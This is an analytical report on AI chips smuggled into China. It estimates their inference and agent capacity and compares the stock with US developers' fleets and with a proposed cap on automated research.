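On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI published an alternative to H100e that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index holds the workload fixed, estimates how much of it each chip could serve, and expresses the result in GB300s. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*), Epoch built it because inference can improve much more than raw arithmetic speed suggests.

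Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that, by this measure, a GB300 in a rack provides about 25 times as much inference as an H100 on agents' work, although it has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed. The GB300 also scores about 1.9 times as high as a B300 in an eight-chip server, which implies that a B300 provides about as much inference as 13 H100s. The GB300 and B300 use the same generation of silicon, so the difference between them comes from linking 72 chips together instead of eight.

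These scores are modelled, but measured results point to gaps at least as large. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that a GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once, 41 times the 1.4 supported by an H200. The test, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, counts how many agents a system can serve while meeting a minimum speed and a maximum delay. Artificial Analysis configured the H200s itself, without the vendor's tuning, and warns that they may be capable of better results.

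In the same test, the GB300's lead falls to about 24 times per megawatt because each GB300 uses more power. Nvidia reports a smaller per-megawatt lead on AgentX, at up to 15 times an H200 server's throughput with DeepSeek V4 Pro. That would be around 26 times per chip if the power difference per chip is about the same. With the larger Kimi K3, Nvidia reports a lead of roughly 80 times per megawatt. Nvidia has an incentive to make its new product look good, but the pattern fits the memory figures, because Kimi K3 is too big for a single H200 server.

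All these comparisons depend on how fast each user's answers must arrive. With GLM 5.3, SemiAnalysis measured 15,727 tokens a second per GB300 when each user got 152 tokens a second. At 274 tokens a second per user, throughput per GB300 fell to 3,637. A research agent that can wait longer for its answers therefore needs much less hardware.

The B200, which smugglers have moved in large numbers, probably scores a little below the B300. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* reports that on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a B200 delivers 255 tokens a second and a B300 delivers 247 when each user gets 75 tokens a second. When each user gets 100, the B200 delivers 117 and the B300 delivers 193. Scaling the B300's index score by these results makes a B200 equivalent to between 8 and 13 H100s. A GB200 in a rack would be equivalent to about 21, since SemiAnalysis found that it had 86% of a GB300's throughput on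 GLM 5.3.

The H200 is harder to rate. IFP explains that it has the same logic die as the H100 but six memory stacks instead of five, and a better type of memory. Its bandwidth is 1.4 times the H100's, and its larger memory should help further with big models. Judged by bandwidth alone, an A100 is worth 0.6 of an H100, about twice its H100e score.

On smaller models, most of these differences shrink or disappear. In an image-generation test that Wccftech reported, a B200 server was 1.65 times as fast as an H100 server, and an H200 server was 1.06 times as fast. The H200 also beat newer H100 results by 6% on the language model Llama 2-70B, according to XPU.pub. For work like this, H100e overstates what a B200 adds.

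### What the diverted mix is worth

Epoch AI's median estimates are 169,000 diverted chips in 2024, about 83% of them Hoppers, and 280,000 in 2025, about half of them Blackwells. The rough breakdown below treats the rest as A100s in 2024 and Hoppers in 2025. Its last column counts each Hopper as one H100 and each Blackwell as 8 to 13 H100s.

| Chips | Number | H100e | Agent work on large models, in H100s |
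| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 29,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 to 17,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 280,000 | 280,000 | 280,000 |
| B200 and B300 | 140,000 | 350,000 | 1.1 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 449,000 | 639,000 | 1.4 to 2.1 million |

For running agents, the stock is equivalent to two to three times as many H100s as its H100e figure suggests. Counting half the Hoppers as H200s, and each H200 as two H100s, would add another 140,000. For image generation, the stock would be equivalent to only about 530,000 H100s, less than the H100e figure.

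The comparison changes greatly when diverted chips are measured against GB300s in racks, the hardware that leading developers have been installing. Counting each GB300 as 25 H100s for inference, the diverted stock's 1.4 to 2.1 million H100s of inference equal 56,000 to 84,000 GB300s. By peak arithmetic, the same stock would equal about 256,000. Compared with a fleet of such racks, diverted chips can therefore do only a fifth to a third of the agent work that their H100e figure implies. American fleets also contain many older chips, so the overall discount should be smaller.

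Blackwells make up less than a third of the diverted chips but around 80% to 86% of this inference capacity. The threat to an inference cap therefore depends more on how many of the chips were Blackwells than on the total number. Another 10,000 smuggled H100s would add little, while 10,000 B200s would add as much inference capacity as 80,000 to 130,000 H100s.

Software could raise or lower these figures. *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), from the optimisation company doubleAI, describes tuned software that ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a smaller model, faster on B200s than any comparable published GB300 result. Its peak throughput was three times that of vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models. Software can evidently change the rack's advantage, at least for models that fit comfortably in one server.

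Cheap storage can also increase a chip's output. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, which ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on one eight-chip B300 server with 512 active coding sessions. The server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour when it kept old context on shared flash drives instead of discarding it once the chips' memory filled up. An owner of smuggled servers could use the same technique.

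### Running the chips without Nvidia

Nvidia's argument that smuggled data centers don't pay without its support could be right about repairs and wrong about software.

Support has value. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports Nvidia's claim that software improvements alone made the same GB300 hardware 2.7 times as fast on one model within six months. A cluster stuck with old software would fall behind quickly. But much of the software is free to download. Quilici and colleagues mostly use public recipes for vLLM and its rival SGLang, and count more than 70 improvements that contributors have made to open-source projects using AgentX as a guide. Nvidia credits part of its own results to DeepGEMM and DeepEP, two open-source libraries written by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

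Direct evidence on repairs is much thinner, but suppose a smuggled cluster loses a third of its working chips every year and its owner can't fix any of them. Over four years it would still average 60% of its original capacity. If a B200 costs $40,000 at the server maker's price and the gray-market buyer pays double, each working B200 effectively costs $133,000. If each one does the inference work of 8 to 13 H100s, that comes to $10,000 to $17,000 per H100 equivalent. A lawful buyer would pay about $25,000 for an H100, even if it never broke.

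These failure rates and prices are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out power and buildings. It still suggests that whether Nvidia's economic argument holds depends on the chip. A smuggled H100 at double the price, with the same losses, would cost about $83,000 per H100-equivalent, which looks like a bad deal for anyone with an alternative. A smuggled B200 can be a worse deal than a lawful B200 but a better one than the older chips that a Chinese company can buy legally.

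The best alternative to a smuggled B200 is probably a rented one in Malaysia, which comes with Nvidia's support and without the markup. Chinese buyers still kept paying gray-market prices in 2025. Some may have wanted to keep their data in China, or expected the rules on renting to tighten, as they did in November 2026.

Power doesn't look like a serious obstacle. Grunewald's 100-megawatt figure for the Supermicro servers implies about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, or a little more. At that rate, 200 chips need 250 kilowatts, and the whole stock needs at least 580 megawatts across the country. Eight-chip servers can run with air cooling, whereas the 72-chip racks need liquid cooling and a building designed for it.

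Poor management may waste more capacity than broken chips do. Well-optimised workloads typically use 35% to 50% of a chip's peak arithmetic, and badly optimised ones as little as 10% to 20%, according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*. Those percentages don't translate directly into inference, but it seems plausible that a skilled operator could get three times as much inference from the same chip as a careless one. Some chips may also stand idle for lack of customers. The 2024 Financial Times headline about low rental prices in China is consistent with this, though it doesn't show which chips were idle.

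### Why small lots matter less for inference than for training

A typical gray-market lot of dozens or a few hundred chips would be nearly useless for training a large model. Training uses thousands of chips to update one set of weights, and they have to exchange results at every step, so a slow link or a failed chip can delay all the others.

For inference, each copy of a model can run independently. A buyer with 200 H100s has 25 eight-chip servers. Two servers can hold a copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro at four bits per weight, so the buyer could run 12 copies, each in a different city. If a chip fails, only one copy goes down. Scattered sites would need more staff, but the chips would lose little speed.

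The type of chip matters more than the number of chips. Artificial Analysis measured 1.4 agents per H200, so 200 H200s could run about 280 agents at once. If a B300 in an eight-chip server can run a bit over half of the GB300's 57.5 agents per chip, as Epoch's index implies, 200 B300s could run about 6,000. One ordinary gray-market order could support a fairly large automated research effort, but only if the chips were Blackwells.

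Scattering chips starts to slow inference when a single copy of the model no longer fits in one server, because the servers then have to exchange data for every token. Mixture-of-experts models are especially demanding because the chips must send each token to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) explains that eight chips in a server share Nvidia's fast links, while traffic between servers uses slower networks. In a 72-chip rack, every chip can send 900 GB a second to the others. The article, which discusses SemiAnalysis's benchmark in *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), reports that such racks were up to 100 times faster than a strong H100 baseline.

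An owner of H100s would need at least three servers, located together and connected by a good network, to run each copy of a model like Kimi K3. The model would run, but slowly and at a high cost per token. Small lots of old chips will become nearly worthless for running the best research agents if those agents require models several times larger. The chips will become more useful if developers keep fitting the same ability into smaller models.

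### Blackwell traces in Chinese models

In November 2026 researchers found a way to tell from a published model what kind of chip its developer had used. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips.

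The method relies on the random numbers to which a developer sets a model's weights before training. Software generates them from a number called a seed. The chip divides this job among its processor cores, so the layout of the random numbers depends on how many cores it has. Training changes the weights but leaves faint traces of their initial values. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced those traces. Two of the models matched the 148 cores of a B200 or B300, and the other four matched the 152 cores of a GB200 or GB300.

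The matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. In a search that large, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above the noise, while the strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the researchers reproduced two of the matches on physical Blackwells. The only alternative they identified is specially configured AMD chips, which they ruled out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and consider very unlikely for the other five models.

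The traces show which chip created the starting weights. It's reasonable to infer that the same type of chip did the training, but the traces don't prove that or show where the chip was. A B200 has 148 cores wherever it runs, so a model trained on smuggled chips looks the same as one trained on rented chips. Unemployment Labs says it hasn't established the location, how the companies got access, or whether anyone broke export rules. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) also mentions overseas data centers as a possible route.

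The core counts provide a weak clue about whether the chips were smuggled or rented. The GB200 and GB300 mostly come in heavy, liquid-cooled racks, which are hard to smuggle and easy to rent. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells were being installed in Malaysia for use by ByteDance, another Chinese developer. Renting therefore seems the more likely explanation for the four models with 152-core traces. The traces for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 match the chips in eight-chip servers, which smugglers are known to handle, but cloud companies rent those out too.

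The traces are also weak evidence of the size of the smuggled stock. Unemployment Labs estimates that five of the training runs used roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwells each for two to three months, or less for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That totals about 7,000 to 9,000 chips, or 5% to 7% of the 140,000 Blackwells in the breakdown above. Chinese developers could have found that many through either route.

Proof that any of these runs used smuggled servers would greatly weaken Nvidia's "dead end" argument. Keeping 1,000 chips working together on one model for weeks is harder than running separate copies of a trained model, so a company that did it without Nvidia's help could certainly run inference.

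## Diverted chips as a share of frontier inference capacity

Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e for its research, training and products at the end of 2025. The median estimate of the diverted stock, 660,000 H100e, equals 38% of that fleet. OpenAI used half of its fleet for inference, and the diverted stock equals about three-quarters of that half. A single developer with all the diverted chips would have had slightly more computing power than SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. But the chips have many owners, and one determined buyer might have gathered about 50,000 H100e.

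### The calculation

The fleet figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and cover the chips that five American developers use, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Google and Meta own huge fleets but give only part of them to their frontier labs, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs.

OpenAI's figure is among the best supported because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the power-based estimate. Anthropic's figure depends mostly on OpenAI's guess, in a memo to investors,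 that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. DeepMind's figure has the widest range, from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as advertising.

If $S$ is the diverted stock, $F$ a developer's fleet and $f$ the fraction of the fleet that does the work in question, the ratio is

$$\frac{S}{fF}.$$

OpenAI used about half of its computing for inference in 2025 and the rest for research and development, so $f$ is about one half. The median estimate gives $660{,}000 / (0.5 \times 1{,}743{,}000)$, or 76%. The table shows this calculation for Epoch's low, median and high estimates of the stock.

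| Compared with, December 2025 | Size, H100e | Low: 290,000 | Median: 660,000 | High: 1.6 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All AI chips sold worldwide | 20 million | 1.5% | 3.3% | 8% |
| The five developers together | 6.13 million | 5% | 11% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 17% | 38% | 92% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 18% | 42% | 101% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 24% | 55% | 134% |
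| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 29% | 66% | 161% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 47% | 107% | 260% |
| OpenAI's inference half | 0.87 million | 33% | 76% | 184% |
| 5% of OpenAI's fleet, a possible research allowance | 87,000 | 3.3 times | 7.6 times | 18 times |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smuggling estimate rather than the estimate of OpenAI's fleet. If both are lognormal with independent errors, the 90% interval for the diverted stock as a share of the fleet is 15% to 93%, only slightly wider than the table's 17% to 92%. These assumptions also give about a 30% chance that the diverted stock was larger than the half of OpenAI's fleet used for inference.

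Epoch AI notes that most of Anthropic's computing expenses in 2025 went to research and training, so Anthropic probably used less than 600,000 H100e for inference. The median estimate of the diverted stock is larger than that.

The 76% ratio for OpenAI is probably too high because Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that may add as much as 25% to OpenAI's fleet. Counting all of those chips as inference capacity would lower the ratio to about 50%.

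OpenAI's chips were also newer and better connected. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet had about three Hoppers for every two Blackwells, or roughly 640,000 Hoppers and 435,000 Blackwells. If the Blackwells are mostly GB200s in racks and each does the agent work of 21 H100s, the median estimate of the diverted stock could do 29% to 43% as much agent work as the half of OpenAI's fleet used for inference. The range is 13% to 19% for the low estimate of the stock and 70% to 104% for the high one. For agents running large models, about a third is therefore a better summary of the ratio than three-quarters.

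All these shares are for December 2025, the latest date for which Epoch has fleet estimates. The fleets have grown a lot since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025. A diverted stock that had not grown this year would now be a much smaller share of any of these fleets.

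### Which comparison suits which argument

Diverted chips make up 3% of the world's AI chips at the median estimate, but the world total includes a lot of computing that has little to do with frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers together probably use less than half of it. Much of the rest is used to select advertisements and posts, generate images and video, or run smaller companies' models. Many of the chips sold by December 2025 were also not yet installed. If 12 to 16 million H100e were running, as Epoch roughly estimates, and all the diverted chips were too, the median share would rise to between 4% and 5.5%.

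The combined fleet of the five developers is a more useful baseline for judging export controls, which are meant to preserve an American lead. The diverted chips equal 11% of that fleet at the median estimate and about a quarter at the high estimate. By this comparison, the controls have failed to stop many chips, but the American lead is still large.

Smuggling looks much more serious when the stock of diverted chips is compared with a single developer's fleet. Individual companies build frontier models, and Anthropic developed and served Claude with a fleet less than twice the size of the median estimate of the stock. A Chinese company with comparable talent and all of the diverted chips could do a great deal. The comparison is misleading if nobody can bring the chips together, and it is little help in judging whether China needed them.

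Customs data provide a rough check on China's overall position. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch's ownership data, which exclude smuggled chips, give Chinese companies about 5.5%. Adding the median estimate of the diverted stock would raise that to about 9%. Its closeness to the 10% figure is only weak support for the smuggling estimate, because the two datasets cover different periods and one measures computing by owner while the other measures it by location.

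Diverted chips would make up 18%, 33% or 54% of the computing capacity in China, depending on the estimate, when added to the 1.36 million H100e of lawful imports and domestic chips that ChinaTalk counted. Their share of inference capacity is probably lower, because the lawful imports include almost 1.5 million H20s. These count as only 224,000 H100e, although ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at inference. If each H20 only equals one H100 at inference, the H20s can do about as much agent work as the lower estimate for the median diverted stock.

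The designers of a cap on automated research would want to compare the hidden capacity someone could put into research with the capacity the cap allows a registered developer. That allowance would be smaller than any of these fleets, because the cap would not restrict serving customers, and the half of OpenAI's capacity used for inference serves about a billion of them.

The AI Futures Project's suggestion would leave 5% of a company's computing for making its models more capable. That is 87,000 H100e for OpenAI and about 79,000 for DeepMind, far below the 250,000 from counting every chip Google owns. A few percent could still support a lot of research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing to run about a million AI researchers at 50 times human thinking speed.

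It is unclear how much inference AI developers already use for research, but the amount seems to be rising very quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month, so a percentage that seems generous or strict today may not seem so in a year.

Even the low estimate of the diverted stock is more than three times what OpenAI could use under a 5% allowance. After adjusting for memory and links, the low estimate is still 1.3 to 1.9 times the allowance, and the median is about three to four times. This comparison is the most worrying, and I think it is the fairest for a research cap, though it needs one large correction.

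### What one operator could gather

The correction accounts for ownership, because the diverted chips would matter this much only if all their owners used them for research. Lawful computing is highly concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The diverted chips seem far more scattered. C4ADS found only 56 in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutions, and gray-market customers often ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

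The largest order that reporters have tied to one end user is probably 2,400 chips for an electrical appliance maker. That is less than 3% of OpenAI's 5% allowance, and it would take 275 such buyers to account for the median stock. Planned data centers were not much bigger on average. Quartz reported that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at about three dozen sites in the country's western deserts, or about 3,200 per site. However, one company could own several sites, and a plan doesn't show that the chips arrived.

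Sellers have handled much larger quantities. At the Financial Times investigation's average price, Gate of the Era's sales of almost $400 million come to about 17,600 H100e. Company-1 allegedly sent about 29,000 H100e to China in three weeks. Both were supplying other people, but one rich customer could have bought a large share of what either supplied. A customer that received half of everything diverted through the Supermicro scheme would have 35,000 to 70,000 H100e.

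A determined buyer could plausibly hold 50,000 H100e, although nobody has publicly identified an owner with that many. That is 3% of OpenAI's fleet, 6% of the half used for inference and 57% of the company's 5% allowance. It would also be a large installation by Chinese standards. Huawei's data center at Horinger, one of the country's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, or about 98,000 H100e if Colossus 2 has reached its planned 1.4 million.

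Zipf's law gives a higher figure. The sizes of companies and cities often follow this rule of thumb, under which the second-largest is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third, and so on. If holdings of diverted chips also followed it, the largest of 1,000 owners would have 13% of the chips, and the largest of 100 owners would have 19%.

| Estimate of the stock | Largest holding, 1,000 owners | Largest holding, 100 owners |
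| --- | --- | --- |
| Low: 290,000 H100e | 39,000 | 56,000 |
| Median: 660,000 H100e | 88,000 | 127,000 |
| High: 1.6 million H100e | 214,000 | 308,000 |

Nobody knows whether Zipf's law applies here. The companies that could afford the largest holdings also have the most to lose from American sanctions, and they can rent chips abroad, so the largest holdings the law predicts may not exist. Still, the table is a reason to treat 50,000 as a mid-range guess that could easily be too low by half.

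Scattered ownership is also less of an obstacle than it may seem, because a developer doesn't need to own its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic built two of the world's largest AI operations on other companies' hardware. A Chinese developer could likewise rent gray-market servers from dozens of owners and run separate copies of a model on each. The Chinese government could arrange something similar on a larger scale. Each additional owner is another person who might reveal the work, so scattered ownership reduces usable capacity most for a private group working in secret and least for one with Beijing's help.

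### Fifty thousand H100e as AI agents

Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the world's new chips could run. It defines an agent as one continuously running session of a model of the kind used in coding tools like Claude Code. Li and Bye started from the projected supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, and calculated how many GB300s' worth of chips it would allow from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied that number by the number of agents each GB300 can run.

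The chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 30 to 170 million with the most capable models, according to Elliot Stewart's October 2026 edition of *The Epoch Brief*. The estimate for Claude Fable 5 is 30 to 60 million. An agent using one of the most capable models therefore needs roughly 11 to 63 times as much hardware as one using DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The same method works for a holding of 50,000 H100e, with these assumptions:

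- The holding has the same mix as the whole diverted stock, which means about 11,000 Blackwells, 22,000 Hoppers and a few A100s.
- For agent work, that mix equals about 4,400 to 6,600 GB300s, after allowing for memory and links.
- Each GB300 runs 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents at once, the rate from Artificial Analysis' agent test.
- Every chip works all the time, and none of them trains models or runs experiments.
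- Frontier models lose no more speed than DeepSeek V4 Pro does on eight-chip servers. This is generous, since larger models usually lose more.

Multiplying these gives 250,000 to 380,000 DeepSeek agents, or 4,000 to 34,000 frontier agents. The next table applies the same rates to the whole stock.

| Diverted chips | Agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Agents on frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One holding of 50,000 H100e | 250,000 to 380,000 | 4,000 to 34,000 |
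| Low estimate of the stock | 1.4 to 2.1 million | 22,000 to 190,000 |
| Median estimate | 3.2 to 4.8 million | 51,000 to 430,000 |
| High estimate | 7.8 to 11.7 million | 120,000 to 1 million |

The number of agents depends most on the mix of chips. A holding of 50,000 H100e could run about 70,000 DeepSeek agents if it consisted entirely of H200s, but about 600,000 if it consisted of 20,000 B300s. The DeepSeek column is the relevant one for most owners of diverted chips, because anyone can download that model. To run Claude or GPT, they would first have to steal the weights.

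On the same assumptions, OpenAI's 5% allowance would support about 1.1 million DeepSeek agents, so the 50,000 H100e could run 22% to 34% as many. That is well below the 57% from comparing H100e alone, but a cap that left out these chips would still miss a lot of research.

An agent running continuously works 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times a full-time employee's 40, so the holding's DeepSeek agents would work as many hours as 1.1 to 1.6 million people. But hours are a poor measure of research. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* treats the number of digital workers and how fully they can replace people as separate questions. In November 2026, Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Hundreds of thousands of weaker agents might mostly repeat one another's ideas, and their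 experiments would also need chips, leaving fewer to run the agents.

### Falling costs raise what a fixed stock can do

The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, according to findings by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that Stewart summarises. At that rate, a task that costs a dollar today would cost about eight cents in a year. An owner of diverted chips could therefore get more research from them every quarter without buying more.

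The owner would get only part of the thirteenfold yearly gain. Some of the fall in prices comes from newer chips, which don't help someone with old H100s, and some may come from sellers accepting lower profits. The rest comes from small models that match last year's large ones and from software that runs models more efficiently. Suppose these improvements in models and software alone make a fixed set of chips five times as productive each year. After one year, 50,000 H100e would do the work that 250,000 do now, nearly three times OpenAI's 5% allowance at today's efficiency.

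OpenAI's registered chips would improve as well. In the formula for the number of AI researchers, $N = A K_{\text{inf}} / c$, a hidden operator and a registered developer with equally good software have the same $A$ and $c$, so

$$\frac{N_{\text{hidden}}}{N_{\text{registered}}} = \frac{K_{\text{hidden}}}{K_{\text{registered}}}.$$

The hidden chips would still have 57% of the computing in OpenAI's allowance, however little computing each task came to need. Their operators would probably fall behind somewhat in what they could do with it, because leading developers keep their best models and methods to themselves for a while. Open-weight models limit how far behind they could fall.

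The ratio stays constant only if the cap stays constant. To hold the total amount of automated research steady, a government would have to lower the cap as efficiency improved, and a fixed hidden stock would then grow relative to lawful capacity even if nobody smuggled another chip. If efficiency rose fivefold in a year, the government would cut OpenAI's allowance from 87,000 H100e to about 17,000. OpenAI would comply, but the hidden operator would keep all 50,000 H100e, almost three times the computing capacity of the largest lawful research program.

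## How quickly diverted capacity can grow

A cap would have to hold for years, so its designers need to know both how many hidden chips there are and how fast more arrive. Epoch AI's median estimates are that smugglers brought in 159,000 H100e in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, or about 40,000 a month in 2025. At the 2025 rate, smuggling would add 100,000 H100e in two and a half months, and in about 22 months it would match the half of OpenAI's fleet that ran models at the end of 2025. But the rate has probably fallen since. The price of a smuggled B300 server rose more than fivefold in a year, and Erich Grunewald, co-author of the CNAS estimate, forecasts that smuggling in 2026 will be only about a tenth of Epoch's figure for 2025.

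### More chips, and faster ones

Although the yearly total in H100e tripled, the number of smuggled chips rose only from 169,000 to 280,000, a factor of 1.7. The rest of the growth came from faster chips. About half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, so the average chip had 1.8 times the peak arithmetic speed of the previous year's average. Switching entirely to Blackwells would raise that average by about another half. Further gains in speed per chip would then have to wait for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin.

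Epoch's 90% interval for 2025 runs from 189,000 to almost 1.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Its quarterly figures are even less certain. Epoch divided the 2024 total among the quarters according to how many H100s Nvidia had produced one quarter earlier, which gives about 9,500 H100e a month at the start of the year and 17,500 at the end. That increase reflects an assumption about how vendors grow rather than a measured trend.

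The table shows how long the whole market would need to bring in three quantities.

| Yearly flow, H100e | 50,000, a large single holding | 87,000, 5% of OpenAI's 2025 fleet | 872,000, OpenAI's 2025 inference half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 (Grunewald's forecast for 2026) | 12 months | 21 months | 17 years |
| 189,000 (low estimate for 2025) | 3 months | 5.5 months | 4.6 years |
| 480,000 (median for 2025) | 5 weeks | 2 months | 22 months |
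| 1.29 million (high estimate for 2025) | 2 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 8 months |

One buyer would get only part of each month's chips and would need longer.

### What limits the flow

Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. It ended the year at about 20 million H100e, so roughly 13 million were new, and smugglers took 3.6% of those. New installations grew 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, so the same calculation for 2024 gives 3.2%. Because these shares are close, smuggling may grow in proportion to chip production when nobody hinders it.

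IFP reports that Nvidia had a backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells in late 2025, so a smuggler who wants an order filled needs a front company that Nvidia or a server maker accepts as a serious customer. *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a Korean article relaying a Financial Times investigation, says that Nvidia asks bulk buyers for at least three years of company records and for proof that most of their managers and owners are not Chinese nationals. A smuggler who loses a large pass-through company therefore can't immediately replace it with a newly registered one, and buying or recruiting an established firm is quicker.

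A single intermediary can carry a large share of the trade. In the year from December 2024, according to 정, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate Speedmatrix imported $4.6 billion of products from Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The United States had put Inspur on its export blacklist in March 2023 but left Aivres off. At the Supermicro scheme's average price of about $17,700 per H100e, $4.6 billion would buy about 260,000 H100e. The newspaper's sources said that much of this hardware went on to China, though Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If all of it did, two companies of that size could have moved everything in Epoch's 2025 estimate.

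Transport is quick by comparison, because a server sent by air arrives in days rather than months. Installation takes longer, though the 2025 rate meant only about 2,900 servers a month. If a server typically spends three months in transit, in storage and waiting for a rack, 120,000 H100e of the stock is not yet working at any given time. This delay postpones the use of the chips but does not lower the long-run rate.

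Price and the availability of legal alternatives determine how much effort diverting chips is worth. The 2025 ban on the H20 shows how strongly the market can react when a legal alternative disappears.

### The H20 ban as a test of the market's speed

Within weeks of the US halt to H20 sales in April 2025, Company-1 was allegedly sending its largest shipments to China. The Financial Times found 44,000 H100e on sale over the next three months, or about 15,000 a month.

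That is close to what China had lost. If its H20 imports, equivalent to 220,000 H100e, arrived over 12 to 15 months, they added an average of 15,000 to 18,000 H100e a month. The smuggled chips found by one newspaper's investigation had therefore nearly replaced the lost arithmetic capacity within weeks, though they replaced less of the inference capacity. If an H20 roughly equals an H100 at running agents, the ban removed the agent capacity of about 100,000 to 125,000 H100s a month, while the chips in the investigation, slightly more than half of them B200s, supplied that of about 40,000 to 60,000.

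At about the same time, B200s were becoming available in volume, which gave smugglers a much better product to sell. The US government also planned to require permits for AI chip exports to many more countries from 15 May, and an analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware thought a surge in Taiwanese shipments to Malaysia could be a rush to beat that deadline. Those shipments had already surged in March, before the H20 ban, so the ban can't have caused all of the increase.

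The speed also depended on servers that were already in Southeast Asia. Company-1 bought an average of $24 million worth of servers a week over two years, then allegedly shipped $170 million worth a week to China. At that pace, it would have used up two years of purchases in 15 weeks. A pass-through company with a stockpile can multiply its shipments for a month or two, but after that its shipments are limited by how many servers it can buy.

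The test gives much less evidence about how the market slows down, because Epoch doesn't know whether July's apparent drop in gray-market demand lasted after China itself blocked the H20.

A similar shock came in November 2026, when BIS restricted Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips abroad. The rule took effect three days after its announcement. Sellers were soon offering thousands of B300s meant for data centers that serve Chinese customers, according to a CNBC story cited in Stan (2026), *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. Smugglers would want these chips, and if 5,000 of them reached China, they would add 12,500 H100e, a quarter of Grunewald's full-year forecast.

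Smuggled servers to replace the lost supply don't seem to have arrived yet. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of South China Morning Post reporting, says that Shenzhen resellers had run out of B300 servers and that buyers were settling for H200s, H100s and even A100s. B300 rental prices in China had risen by almost 10% since mid-November, while in the United States they had fallen from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. Lost supply led to smuggled servers within weeks in 2025, but this time it has so far raised prices instead. Three weeks is a short period to judge by, however.

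### Prices and seizures in 2026

Nobody has published an estimate of actual smuggling in 2026 comparable to Epoch's for 2025. The best evidence is the black-market price of a server with eight B300s. In June, TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that this price had more than doubled in six months. The Chinese technology site 快科技, in *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), attributed the rise to American action against re-exports through other countries and put the American price at about $400,000. By early November, the black-market price had more than doubled again. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, linked that rise to Nvidia's own limits on Chinese rentals abroad, which came before the BIS rule. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported that the servers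 were still openly for sale later that month at five to six times the American price.

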